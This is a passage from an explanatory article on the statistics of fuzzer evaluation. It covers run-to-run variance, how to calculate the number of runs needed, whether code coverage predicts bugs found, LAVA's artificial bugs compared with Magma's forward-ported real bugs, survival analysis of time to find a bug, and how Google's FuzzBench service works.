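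This is good advice for a person choosing a fuzzer, who has to pick one anyway. It is less convincing for a paper that claims an improvement, because readers who see one low p-value may not realize that it was the best of 55. Schloegel and colleagues recommend first testing whether the fuzzers differ at all, using a bootstrap version of ANOVA, and then running follow-up tests that correct for the number of pairs. One of these, Dunnett's method, compares every other fuzzer with a single reference fuzzer, which takes ten comparisons instead of 55. Most papers propose one new fuzzer and mainly need to compare it with the one it is based on. If the researchers specify that comparison and the program they will fuzz before they start, that single test needs no correction.

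### Why identical runs differ

A fuzzer makes its random choices using a number generator, and most fuzzers let the user fix the generator's starting value, called the random seed. The random seed is unrelated to seed files. The generator produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same random seed, but two runs that share a random seed may still differ.

They usually aren't, as Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*. One reason is that fuzzers derived from AFL spend more effort on saved inputs that run quickly, and the time an input takes depends slightly on the machine's temperature and what else it is running. A tiny delay can make the fuzzer choose a different input next, which leads to different mutations and makes the two runs diverge.

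The program under test can also behave differently when given the same input. AFL++ measures how consistently an input runs the same code, and it rated Bloaty, a tool that analyzes compiled programs, as 100 percent stable. Yet two runs on Bloaty diverged within seconds. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to an operating system request that occasionally failed, which sent Bloaty down a slightly different path without changing its visible behavior. As a result, the fuzzer saved an input in some runs because it appeared to reach new code, and discarded the same input in others. AFL++ missed the instability because it checks only the inputs it has saved.

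Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the machine alone by modifying AFL++ so that it never ran the program under test. Across runs, the number of inputs processed in 23 hours had a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.8 percent on a local server and 3.6 percent on Google's cloud.

Results on real programs varied far more. The researchers ran AFL++ about 100 times on each of ten programs that scored as fully stable on its own measure, with a fixed random seed and with saved inputs processed in order. On zlib, a compression library, the slowest run processed 267 million inputs and the fastest 1,655 million. The CV was 37 percent with these settings and 15 percent with AFL++'s normal ones. On six of the ten programs, the CV was higher with the settings meant to make runs more predictable.

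Zhang and colleagues changed two settings at once, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the random seed from that of the ordering rule. But it shows that fixing the seed doesn't make runs repeatable. Even if runs were repeatable, researchers would still need many different seeds, because running the same lucky sequence 100 times wouldn't show how the fuzzer usually performs.

### Nine repeats of the same experiment

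Most users care less about how many inputs a fuzzer processes than about how much code those inputs reach, and this coverage varies less from run to run. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether it still varied enough to change the outcome of a comparison. They searched the FuzzBench archives for experiments that had used identical versions of the same fuzzers and found nine from spring 2021. Each compared 11 fuzzers on 22 programs, with 20 runs planned for each fuzzer on each program.

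They ranked the fuzzers on each program by median coverage. The nine rankings agreed on only one program, the image library libpng, though they should have agreed on every program if 20 runs were enough to establish an order. One fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another.

The rankings make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a ranking can't show a tie. On the data-transfer library curl, honggfuzz beat AFL++ on May 25, and AFL++ beat honggfuzz four days later. Across all nine experiments, their averages were 17,965 and 17,960 code regions, so the order on any one day hardly matters. On a small part of systemd, which manages services on Linux, AFL, AFLFast and AFL++ all averaged 640 regions. By contrast, on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, AFL averaged 102 regions and AFL++ averaged 4,443, a difference too large for chance to plausibly reverse.

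The repeats are therefore strong evidence against claims based on small differences in rank. A fuzzer that comes first by a fraction of a percent may well come second or fifth if someone repeats the experiment. But the repeats do show clearly whether AFL++ explores libpcap better than AFL.

*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) treats variation in coverage as a property of the particular fuzzer and program together, and of how long they have been running. This fits the figures from Zhang and colleagues better than their own conclusion that variation depends more on the program than on the fuzzer. Some programs in their data have a CV below 1 percent with every fuzzer, but on lcms, a color-management library, AFLFast had a CV of 29 percent and libFuzzer 4 percent. A researcher planning an experiment should therefore measure the CV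 for the specific fuzzer and program instead of copying it from another fuzzer.

### Calculating the number of runs

Zhang and colleagues adapt a standard approximation for the U test to estimate how many runs a comparison needs:

n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 · CV)) − ½)²

- n is the number of runs of each fuzzer.
- P is the true gain: how much higher the new fuzzer's average is, as a share of the baseline's average.
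- CV is the baseline's coefficient of variation.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve is less than z standard deviations above the average, so Φ(0) is ½.

The constant 1.80 comes from two choices. Zhang and colleagues use a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so they test only for an improvement and have a 5 percent chance of reporting one when the fuzzers are equally good. They also ask for 95 percent statistical power, meaning a 95 percent chance of detecting a gain of size P if it exists. Each choice corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations on a bell curve, and (1.645 + 1.645)²/6 is 1.80.

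In the formula, Φ(P / (√2 · CV)) would be the true value of Â12 if both fuzzers' results followed bell curves of the same width. The number of runs needed depends on how far this value is from ½, the value for two equal fuzzers.

Suppose the CV is 10 percent and the new fuzzer is really 5 percent better. Then P / (√2 · CV) is 0.05/0.141, or 0.354, and Φ(0.354) is 0.638. Subtracting ½ leaves 0.138, whose square is 0.0191. Dividing 1.80 by 0.0191 gives about 95 runs of each fuzzer. At 24 hours per run, the two fuzzers together need about 190 days of processor time for a single program.

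The same formula gives the smallest gain that an experiment can reliably detect:

| Runs of each fuzzer | Smallest detectable gain, as a multiple of the CV | With a CV of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.5% |

Small gains take many runs to detect because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. On one program with a CV of 5 percent, a team would need about 190 runs of each fuzzer to detect a gain as small as DARWIN's 1.73 percent.

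An experiment with too few runs can still detect a real gain. With 20 runs, a CV of 10 percent and a true gain of 5 percent, the test has about a 45 percent chance of detecting the difference. But the experiments that detect it will tend to be those in which luck made the gain look bigger than it was. If researchers publish mainly those experiments, the published improvements will be exaggerated even though every p-value is correct.

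Zhang and colleagues' choice of 95 percent power is demanding. Many researchers accept 80 percent, which cuts the 95 runs in the example to 54. Keeping 95 percent power but using a two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the new fuzzer is worse, raises the number of runs from 95 to 114. The formula is an approximation that Zhang and colleagues consider valid for ten runs or more. It can be quite inaccurate when results are far from a bell curve, as they are when a fuzzer gets stuck in some runs but not in others.

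The researchers applied a more general version of the formula to 20 of the programs in the FuzzBench archives. Twenty runs were enough for 54.63 percent of fuzzer pairs. Another 30 percent needed more, but had enough when the nine experiments were combined, which gave each fuzzer more than 100 runs on each program. The remaining 15 percent needed more runs than the combined experiments provided.

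These percentages come from observed differences, which are uncertain, so the larger estimates shouldn't be taken literally. By the formula, separating MOpt from AFLFast on libpng would take 29,378 runs, which in practice means that the two fuzzers are equally good there.

The 54.63 percent figure is also probably too optimistic for a typical paper. It includes many pairs of unrelated fuzzers, which are easier to tell apart, whereas researchers usually compare a new fuzzer with the one they modified. On each of the 20 programs, 20 runs were not enough to distinguish at least one pair of AFL-based fuzzers.

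Fewer runs can be enough when the differences are large. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting the number of runs from 20 to five did not significantly change its benchmark scores or its conclusions about which fuzzers did better. This is compatible with the formula, which requires few runs when the difference is large, but it is no reason to expect five runs to be enough when two fuzzers perform similarly.

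### What counts as a run

The formula assumes that each run repeats everything that chance can affect. It is easy to violate this assumption when an AI model does part of the work. To fuzz a library, researchers need a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions. Several recent tools use a language model to write the harness, and the model writes a different one each time.

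*FuzzAgent* (2026), which introduces one of these tools, describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of chance. For each library, its developers generated harnesses five times, then fuzzed each result five times for 24 hours. For FuzzAgent, coverage varied on average by 1.28 percent between fuzzing runs on the same harness and by 10.07 percent between harnesses.

If a team generated one harness and fuzzed it 25 times, the standard error from fuzzing, which measures the uncertainty in the average, would be only about 0.26 percent. But the harness itself might be 10 percent better or worse than the tool usually produces, and fuzzing it more would not reveal this. Generating five harnesses and fuzzing each one five times would reduce the uncertainty from the harnesses to about 4.5 percent. It would still be a mistake to treat those 25 runs as independent in a U test, because runs on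 the same harness share its strengths or weaknesses.

PromeFuzz, an earlier tool, reportedly achieved 1.22 times the coverage of a competitor, PromptFuzz, but its developers had generated harnesses only once per library. When FuzzAgent's developers repeated both harness generation and fuzzing five times, PromeFuzz reached only 0.95 times PromptFuzz's coverage on the 15 libraries that both could handle. They attribute the reversal to variation between harnesses. FuzzAgent competes with both tools, and other details of the setup may have differed, but the variation they measured is easily large enough to explain the reversal.

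### Choosing the programs

The choice of programs is another source of chance, and extra runs on the same programs can't reduce it. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect with a framework called SENF. The study tested AFL, three fuzzers based on it and several AFL variants on 42 programs written for a government hacking contest, each containing one known bug. Most comparisons used 30 runs of up to 24 hours.

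SENF compares the fuzzers on each program using significance tests and effect sizes, and ranks them by how quickly they found the bug. A fuzzer's final score is its average rank across all programs. Averaging ranks stops one program with very long times from dominating the result, but it hides whether a fuzzer won by a minute or by ten hours.

AFL and FairFuzz scored clearly higher than AFLFast after ten runs, but after 30 the three were level. Paaßen and colleagues advise teams with limited computing time to prefer more runs over longer ones. But on the programs they tested, timeouts below eight hours could give misleading results, so teams can shorten runs only so far.

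They then drew random subsets of the programs and recalculated the scores. Even with 35 of the 42 programs, some subsets ranked the fuzzers in a noticeably different order. For example, FairFuzz beat AFL++ in some of these subsets, although AFL++ was ahead on the full set. The median evaluation in the survey by Klees and colleagues used seven programs.

Zhang and colleagues' main practical advice is to run a small pilot experiment to find programs that separate fuzzers well, then a large experiment on those programs. They don't expect anyone to run thousands of trials. Choosing programs this way saves a lot of computing time, since there is little point in running 11 fuzzers for weeks on a program where they all reach the same 640 regions.

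But it can also bias the benchmark toward finding differences. Suppose a new fuzzer is 10 percent better than its baseline on five programs out of 20 and no better on the other 15. Its average gain is 2.5 percent. A pilot would tend to select the five programs where it is better, and the large experiment would then show a gain of about 10 percent with high statistical confidence. That figure is accurate only for the selected programs, so it would mislead someone who wants to fuzz a program of their own.

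Reusing the pilot runs in the final analysis makes the bias worse. Some programs will have looked promising only because one fuzzer got lucky in the pilot, and those lucky runs would then count as evidence.

Researchers can avoid most of this by running the pilot with fuzzers other than the two they want to compare and discarding the pilot results once they have chosen the programs. They should also report how many programs they rejected because the fuzzers performed alike. Pilot runs of the two fuzzers are still useful for estimating the CV, as long as researchers use the estimate only to decide how many runs they need.

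## Does reaching more code mean finding more bugs?

The number of runs a comparison needs depends partly on what researchers measure in each run. People use fuzzers to find bugs, but researchers often measure coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer reaches, instead of counting bugs. Of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues surveyed, 14 used coverage to judge a fuzzer, while only about a quarter counted bugs directly.

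One reason to compare fuzzers by code coverage is that a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. Another is that bugs are rare. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) chose versions of programs known to have more bugs than usual, but in seven of the 24 programs, no more than two of their ten fuzzers found any. When two fuzzers both find nothing, a bug count can't show which is better, and a completely broken fuzzer would get the same score.

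Bug counts are also noisy because finding a bug is a rare event. Suppose a program has one bug, which the baseline finds in 50 percent of its runs and a new fuzzer finds in 55 percent. Detecting that gain with 95 percent power would take more than 2,000 runs of each fuzzer. If the new fuzzer also covered 10 percent more code, and coverage had a standard deviation of 5 percent of its mean, about ten runs of each would be enough to detect the coverage gain. Zhang and colleagues call bug counts too coarse and sporadic to capture small differences, and they measured speed and coverage in their own experiments.

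### Running faulty code without triggering the fault

A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a bug in it. Suppose a function averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by the length of the list. Testing it with any non-empty list runs every line, but the program divides by zero only when the list is empty. Other bugs depend on the order in which code runs. For example, one part of a program may free memory that another part later tries to use, and a fuzzer can run both parts many times without running them in that order.

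Bugs are also very sparse compared with code. The version of the network analyzer Wireshark that Böhme and colleagues tested has about 526,000 branches and ten known bugs. A fuzzer could reach thousands of extra branches without getting closer to any of those bugs.

Conversely, a fuzzer can keep finding bugs after its coverage has nearly stopped growing. In the first 15 minutes of the same experiments, the fuzzers reached most of the branches they would ever reach. Böhme and colleagues also cite an older study of random testing, in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent.

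Some fuzzers aren't designed to maximize coverage. AFLGo concentrates on parts of the program that its user has selected as likely to contain errors, so total coverage is a poor measure of how well it works.

### The argument over test suites

Software engineers had already argued about whether coverage is a good measure of a test suite, the collection of tests that developers write for their own program. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 suites of three to 3,000 tests each, drawn at random from the tests of five large Java programs. They then created thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate fault, and scored each suite by how many it detected.

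"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" found that test suites with higher coverage detected clearly more mutants when suite size was ignored. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. Much of coverage's apparent benefit came from suite size, because bigger suites both run more code and catch more faults. Klees and colleagues cited this study when they warned that the link between coverage and bugs might be weak.

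Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. They compared complete test suites across 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes pointed out that this could happen because size and coverage are so closely correlated that the model can't separate their effects.

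Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because random suites of a set size are unrealistic. Developers often add a test to cover code that no existing test runs, so their effort to increase coverage makes the suite larger. Holding size fixed then removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

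For a fuzzer, the equivalent of size is running time. A fuzzer that runs longer covers more code and finds more bugs, whether or not the extra coverage leads to the extra bugs. But here researchers have a good reason to hold time fixed, because someone choosing between two fuzzers has the same number of hours to run either one.

### Ten fuzzers on 24 programs

Böhme and colleagues examined how coverage and the number of bugs found grow together, and whether the fuzzer that covers more code also finds more bugs. They tested ten fuzzers, including AFL, AFL++, AFLFast, honggfuzz and libFuzzer, on 24 C programs from OSS-Fuzz. Each fuzzer ran on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total.

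The researchers identified the bugs after the runs instead of starting from a list of known ones, so a fuzzer also got credit for bugs nobody had anticipated. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped reports that had the same type of error and the same three most recent function calls, which left 409 groups. Two professional engineers then merged the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 235 bugs.

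The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely coverage and the number of bugs found grew together. It is 1 if two quantities always rise together, 0 if they show no such tendency, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation averaged 0.91 across the 17 programs they analyzed, ranging from 0.61 on libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, to more than 0.99 on arrow, a data-processing library.

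This correlation largely reflects the passage of time. The researchers measured coverage every 15 minutes, and neither coverage nor the number of bugs found can fall during a run. The two would therefore tend to rise together even if coverage were useless for choosing between fuzzers.

They then ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by average coverage and once by average number of bugs. The correlation between these rankings was only 0.50 after 23 hours and 0.38 after one hour.

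### How both results can be true

In this invented example, coverage and bugs are strongly correlated, but they give opposite rankings:

| Fuzzer | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 branches, 1 bug | 2,100 branches, 4 bugs | 3,100 branches, 7 bugs |
| B | 1,050 branches, 2 bugs | 2,050 branches, 5 bugs | 3,050 branches, 8 bugs |
| C | 1,000 branches, 3 bugs | 2,000 branches, 6 bugs | 3,000 branches, 9 bugs |

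Each fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, so the correlation between coverage and bugs found is 1 within each fuzzer's results. It is 0.8 across all nine cells. Yet at every point in time, the fuzzer with the most coverage has found the fewest bugs, so someone who chose by coverage would pick A, the worst of the three at finding bugs.

The real rankings were much closer than this, and some of the differences between them were too small to matter. Böhme and colleagues therefore also compared the fuzzers in pairs, counting only cases where the two differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found. At the 5 percent significance level, the fuzzer that covered more code found fewer bugs on 11 percent of programs.

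Eleven percent sounds low, but two measures can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of programs on which the measures agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose fuzzer A wins on 90 percent of programs by each measure. If the two measures were unrelated, they would still agree on 82 percent of programs, so agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44. In the study, the average kappa at the 5 percent level was 0.53, which researchers conventionally call weak agreement.

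When the differences in coverage and bugs both had to be significant at the 0.0001 level, kappa rose to 0.87 and the measures disagreed on only 4 percent of programs. But only 11 of the 45 pairs of fuzzers met that standard, and kappa was lower, 0.33, at the intermediate level of 0.001. Someone who has measured only coverage also can't know whether the difference in bugs would be significant. When the researchers required a p-value below 0.0001 for coverage alone, the measures disagreed on 18 percent of programs.

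More runs did not remove the disagreement between the rankings. When the researchers ran every fuzzer 60 times on ten of the programs, agreement barely improved after the first 20 runs. The choice of programs mattered much more. Across random sets of five programs, agreement ranged from negligible to very strong, so a study with that few programs could have supported almost any conclusion about coverage.

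### Are bug counts any more reliable?

If coverage and bug counts disagree, the bug counts may be unreliable. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, a follow-up that Böhme also worked on, tested this with the 2022 data for nine of the fuzzers. They randomly split 16 test targets into two halves thousands of times, each time ranking the fuzzers on each half and checking how well the two rankings matched.

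Rankings by coverage matched well between the two halves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For rankings by bugs, the average was only 0.37, and a fuzzer that ranked first on one half often ranked between fourth and sixth on the other.

A measure can be consistent without being good. Ranking fuzzers alphabetically, for example, would give the same order on both halves every time. Madadi and colleagues therefore also checked how well coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other, and found a correlation of 0.63. So coverage on eight programs predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in the other eight better than bug counts on the first eight did.

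Noise in the bug counts limits how well anything can predict them. A standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here that gives 0.63/√(0.84 × 0.37), or about 1.1. A true correlation can't be higher than 1, so this estimate is imprecise, as expected with only nine fuzzers. But it suggests that noise could explain most or all of the disagreement between the general rankings.

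Much of this noise comes from which bugs a set of programs happens to contain, and running the same programs more often doesn't reduce it. Someone choosing a fuzzer for programs in general can therefore rely on coverage more than the 2022 study suggested. The earlier warning still applies to someone testing one particular program, because a fuzzer with lower coverage may really be better at triggering its few bugs.

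The advantage of coverage also depends on the benchmark. Magma is a collection of programs into which researchers reinserted known bugs. On Magma, bug rankings were more consistent, at 0.60, and coverage predicted them about equally well, at 0.61.

### Counting "unique" crashes

The other common proxy is the number of "unique" crashes. AFL counts a crash as unique if the input took an edge that no earlier crashing input had taken, or missed an edge that all earlier ones had taken. If a program handles inputs that start with "a" separately from all others, but both paths lead to the same faulty function, AFL can report two unique crashes for one bug. Real programs have many such branches, which is how nine bugs in cxxfilt could produce more than 57,000 "unique" crashes.

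The overcounting made AFLFast look much better than it was. On cxxfilt, Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast had a large lead in crashing inputs, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. When they counted bugs instead, AFLFast found only slightly more per run, with a p-value of 0.066. AFLFast may well have a small advantage, which this result doesn't rule out, but a researcher who counted only crashes would have reported a huge advantage and been nearly certain of it.

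Seven of the 32 teams in their survey used stack hashes instead. When a program crashes, the call stack lists the functions that were still running, starting with the most recent. A stack hash condenses the first few entries, usually three to five, into a short code, and researchers treat crashes with the same code as one bug. Stack hashing worked much better on cxxfilt, but it still produced nearly 600 hashes for nine bugs, including 362 for a single bug.

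Stack hashes can also hide bugs. Suppose two faulty functions each corrupt some text and then pass it to the same printing function. The program crashes while printing in both cases, and the crashes may have the same hash. In cxxfilt, about 16 percent of the hashes came from more than one bug. The rarest of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both inputs had hashes that other bugs also produced. A researcher who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

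The 2022 study also shows why people often have to do the last step of counting bugs by hand. Its automatic grouping, a form of stack hashing, would have given a total of 409 bugs, but the two engineers' manual work reduced it to 235.

Crash counts can still identify the better fuzzer. When Böhme and colleagues compared pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly in both unique crashes and bugs, the same fuzzer was ahead on both measures for 97 percent of programs. This fits the cxxfilt result, in which AFLFast was ahead on both. Crash counts are much worse evidence of how far ahead a fuzzer is, which matters when deciding whether switching is worth the effort.

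### What a coverage result can support

A coverage experiment can show that fuzzer A reaches more code than fuzzer B in the programs tested. If B never ran a program's code for reading compressed files, it can't have found any bugs there, and B's developers know what to work on. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise recommend using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target for test suites.

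Coverage rankings also stabilize sooner than bug rankings. In the FuzzBench data, Madadi and colleagues found that the overall coverage ranking after one hour had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking after 23 hours. Bug rankings took 21 hours to reach the same level. A team trying many small changes to its fuzzer can therefore use short coverage experiments to decide which ones to test fully.

Böhme and colleagues recommend that published comparisons report both coverage and bugs. With bug counts, readers can tell when a fuzzer with higher coverage is mostly reaching harmless code. Coverage can help them detect when a team has tuned its fuzzer, perhaps without noticing, to the particular bugs in a benchmark. Böhme and colleagues cite Andreas Zeller and colleagues, who found a severe case of this in a well-known fuzzing paper.

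They also advise using at least ten programs and measuring every fuzzer's coverage with the same standard tool. AFL's own count of execution paths, which is similar to the measure that favored EcoFuzz, was an especially poor guide to which fuzzer was better at finding bugs. Even when two fuzzers differed at the 0.0001 significance level on both paths and bugs, the one that did better on paths did worse on bugs for 26 percent of programs.

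Coverage becomes less useful once all the fuzzers have reached nearly all the code they will ever reach, as may have happened with AFL++. Zhang and colleagues warn that in long runs, further gains become too small to measure. Researchers then need to compare the bugs the fuzzers find, which they can do only if the test programs contain enough bugs.

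## What do Magma and FuzzBench measure, and how well?

Counting the bugs a fuzzer finds is much easier when the program's bugs are already known. Few programs come with a list of their bugs, so researchers have built benchmarks, standard sets of programs for comparing fuzzers. Magma is a benchmark of real programs with known bugs. FuzzBench is a service that runs fuzzers on a standard set of programs and mainly measures coverage. Both avoid the artificial bugs that earlier benchmarks relied on.

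### Artificial bugs

Paaßen and colleagues took their 42 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. The contest's collection has 131 small programs with 590 deliberate bugs. The bugs are varied, and each comes with an input that triggers it. But Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) objected in *Magma* that the programs are too small and simple to show how well a fuzzer explores complex software. The collection also offers no easy way to tell which bug caused a given crash.

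*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) described a way to insert artificial bugs into real programs automatically. LAVA could add a bug to a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds, whereas an earlier team had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs.

LAVA runs the program on a sample input and tracks where each byte ends up in memory. It looks for bytes that the program copies but hardly uses, such as those in an unused field of a file header. Changing these bytes doesn't change which path the program takes. LAVA then finds a later point in the same run where a wrong value could damage memory, and adds code there that depends on those bytes.

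Suppose the program copies some data to the memory address d, and b holds four unused bytes of the input. LAVA changes the address to:

d + (b == 0x6c617661) × b

The number 0x6c617661 is ASCII for "lava". If b holds that value, the comparison equals 1 and the program writes to an address far outside the memory it should use. Otherwise, the comparison equals 0 and the program works as before. LAVA then puts those four letters into the sample input and checks that the program crashes.

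LAVA-M, the best-known benchmark made this way, consists of four small Unix utilities with 2,265 bugs. At first, tools found few of them. Given five hours per program, a fuzzer that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues chose not to name found 16, and a symbolic execution tool, which works out mathematically what input would send a program down a given path, found 27.

### Why LAVA's bugs are unlike real ones

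A random guess at four bytes is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But the program contains the right bytes as a constant, so a fuzzer can collect all the program's constants and try each one.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps. They used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs with artificial bugs, most of which came from LAVA. In one comparison, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs, and 655 when given a dictionary (a list of values to insert into inputs) made from each program's constants.

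A score on LAVA-M therefore mostly shows whether a fuzzer has some way of dealing with constants. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on the benchmark, whose largest program, `who`, contains 94 percent of the bugs. AFL++ found 819 bugs in `who` and honggfuzz found 750, while the other five found at most one each. One of those five, MOpt, was among the two best fuzzers on Magma's real bugs. LAVA also added so much code to `who` that the original program made up only 5.3 percent of the result.

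Bundt and colleagues tried to make the bugs harder to find by requiring three values from the input to satisfy an equation, such as x × y − z = C, where C is a constant. Some fuzzers set x and y to zero, so they again had to match only one value to a constant.

The programs in the study also contained 50 real bugs from the public CVE catalog. None of the eight fuzzers found any of them, although the experiments included runs of up to 28 days.

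One likely reason is that LAVA inserts bugs only into code that a recorded run executed, because it needs that run to be sure that an input can trigger the bug. A fuzzer that starts from a similar seed file already reaches this code and only has to find the bytes that trigger the bug. Bundt and colleagues found that the real bugs tended to lie much farther from the main path that fuzzers explore.

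This comparison may slightly overstate the difference. LAVA's bugs crash a program without a memory sanitizer, so the researchers compiled the programs without one, but some real bugs cause no visible failure unless a sanitizer is used. The fuzzers may have triggered a few of the 50 real bugs without detecting them. But it's hard to believe that this explains all the missed bugs, and three of LAVA's developers helped write the critique. Schloegel and colleagues note that researchers generally no longer recommend artificial bugs for evaluating fuzzers.

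### How Magma puts real bugs back

Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma from bugs that developers had already found and fixed in widely used programs. They added each bug by hand, in four steps:

1. Find a report of a past bug and the change to the code that fixed it.
2. Undo that fix in the latest version of the program.
3. Work out the exact condition under which the code goes wrong.
4. Insert a check, called a canary, just before the faulty code.

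The researchers put old bugs back into the latest version of a program, which they call forward-porting. This let them collect bugs from many years in one program. Using an old version that still has the bug would be less work, but an old version usually contains only a few of the known bugs, along with others that have no canary.

The canary distinguishes reaching a bug from triggering it, which coverage can't do. In the earlier example of a function that averages a list, a canary just before the division records that the fuzzer has reached the bug whenever the program gets to that point. If the list is empty, so that the division will fail, the canary also records that the fuzzer has triggered the bug.

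A fuzzer can trigger a bug and still not detect it. In one bug in the image library libpng, two ways of looking up the size of an image's color table can return different sizes. The program keeps running, and no sanitizer treats the mismatch as an error. Magma's canary can record the bug, but a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will never report it.

The researchers wrote the canaries as calculations without branches so that they wouldn't help the fuzzer. An ordinary "if" statement would have added a new branch to the program, and a fuzzer guided by coverage would have worked toward it. Each canary also stops recording once the current input has triggered a bug, because that bug may corrupt memory and make a second one appear that the input would not have caused by itself.

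### What seven fuzzers found

The first version of Magma had 118 bugs in seven programs, among them libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on them, with ten runs of 24 hours and another ten of seven days for each combination. The runs took 200,000 CPU hours.

In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together reached 74 bugs and triggered 43, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Reaching a bug was often easier than triggering it. For example, every fuzzer reached one OpenSSL bug within about ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average.

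For example, another bug in libpng makes the program divide by zero if an image is exactly 1,431,655,765 pixels wide. The program multiplies the width by three, for the three color channels, and adds one. The result is one too large to fit in 32 bits, so it wraps around to zero. A fuzzer can't copy this width from the program, as it can with a LAVA constant, because the number doesn't appear there. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug.

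Honggfuzz and MOpt did best, with significant leads over the other fuzzers on three of the seven programs. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL (a version of AFL with symbolic execution) performed similarly on most programs, and the small differences in their average bug counts were usually not significant.

The timeout affected these results too. Honggfuzz triggered bugs faster in the 24-hour runs, but over seven days MOpt triggered 11 further bugs that honggfuzz never triggered. The better choice might therefore depend on whether someone fuzzes each new version of a program overnight or can fuzz for a week.

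### Bugs that some runs never find

Because Magma records when a fuzzer triggers each bug, researchers can compare how quickly fuzzers trigger bugs as well as how many they trigger. Comparing times is difficult when some runs end before the fuzzer triggers the bug.

Suppose two fuzzers each get five 24-hour runs. A finds a bug after 2, 6 and 10 hours, and misses it in the other two runs. B finds it every time, after 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 hours. If a researcher averages only the successful runs, A takes 6 hours and B takes 16, so A looks much better despite its two misses. Counting each miss as 24 hours gives A an average of 13.2 hours, but this is too low, since A might have needed another week to find the bug in those runs.

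Survival analysis avoids making up a number for the missing times. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. For fuzzers, it estimates the probability that a bug "survives", meaning that the fuzzer has still not found it, after each length of time:

| Time | A: bug not yet found | B: bug not yet found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 100% |
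| 6 hours | 60% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 40% | 100% |
| 16 hours | 40% | 40% |
| 20 hours | 40% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 0% |

A is the better choice for short runs and B for long ones, which no single average could show.

Hazimeh and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which can also handle runs that stop early. Suppose one of A's two unsuccessful runs ended after eight hours because the machine failed. At two hours, one of the five runs finds the bug, so the bug's survival is 4/5. At six hours, one of the remaining four finds it, which multiplies survival by 3/4. At ten hours, one of the two runs still going finds it, which multiplies survival by 1/2. The estimate is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30 percent, rather than 40 percent.

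The estimate falls because nobody knows whether the interrupted run would have found the bug later. Treating the outcome as unknown is fair only if the interruption had nothing to do with the fuzzer's chances of finding the bug. If a fuzzer tends to exhaust the machine's memory when it is stuck, discarding the rest of those runs makes the fuzzer look better than it is.

### How FuzzBench works

Comparing fuzzers thoroughly takes a lot of time and money. Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) estimated in *FuzzBench* that running each of ten fuzzers on 20 programs, with 20 trials of 24 hours per program, takes about 11 years of processor time and could cost more than $2,000 on Google's cloud. Some researchers told them that setting up an evaluation had taken several months.

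Google released FuzzBench in March 2020 as a free service for evaluating fuzzers. A researcher writes about 100 lines of code specifying how to build and run a fuzzer, then submits the code with a request for an experiment. Google runs the experiment and publishes a report. Researchers who have not yet published their fuzzer can ask Google to keep the code and results private.

By default, FuzzBench runs each fuzzer 20 times on each of 22 programs from OSS-Fuzz, for 23 hours each time. It stops at 23 hours because it uses Google's cheapest cloud machines, which cost a fifth of the normal price but can't run for more than a day.

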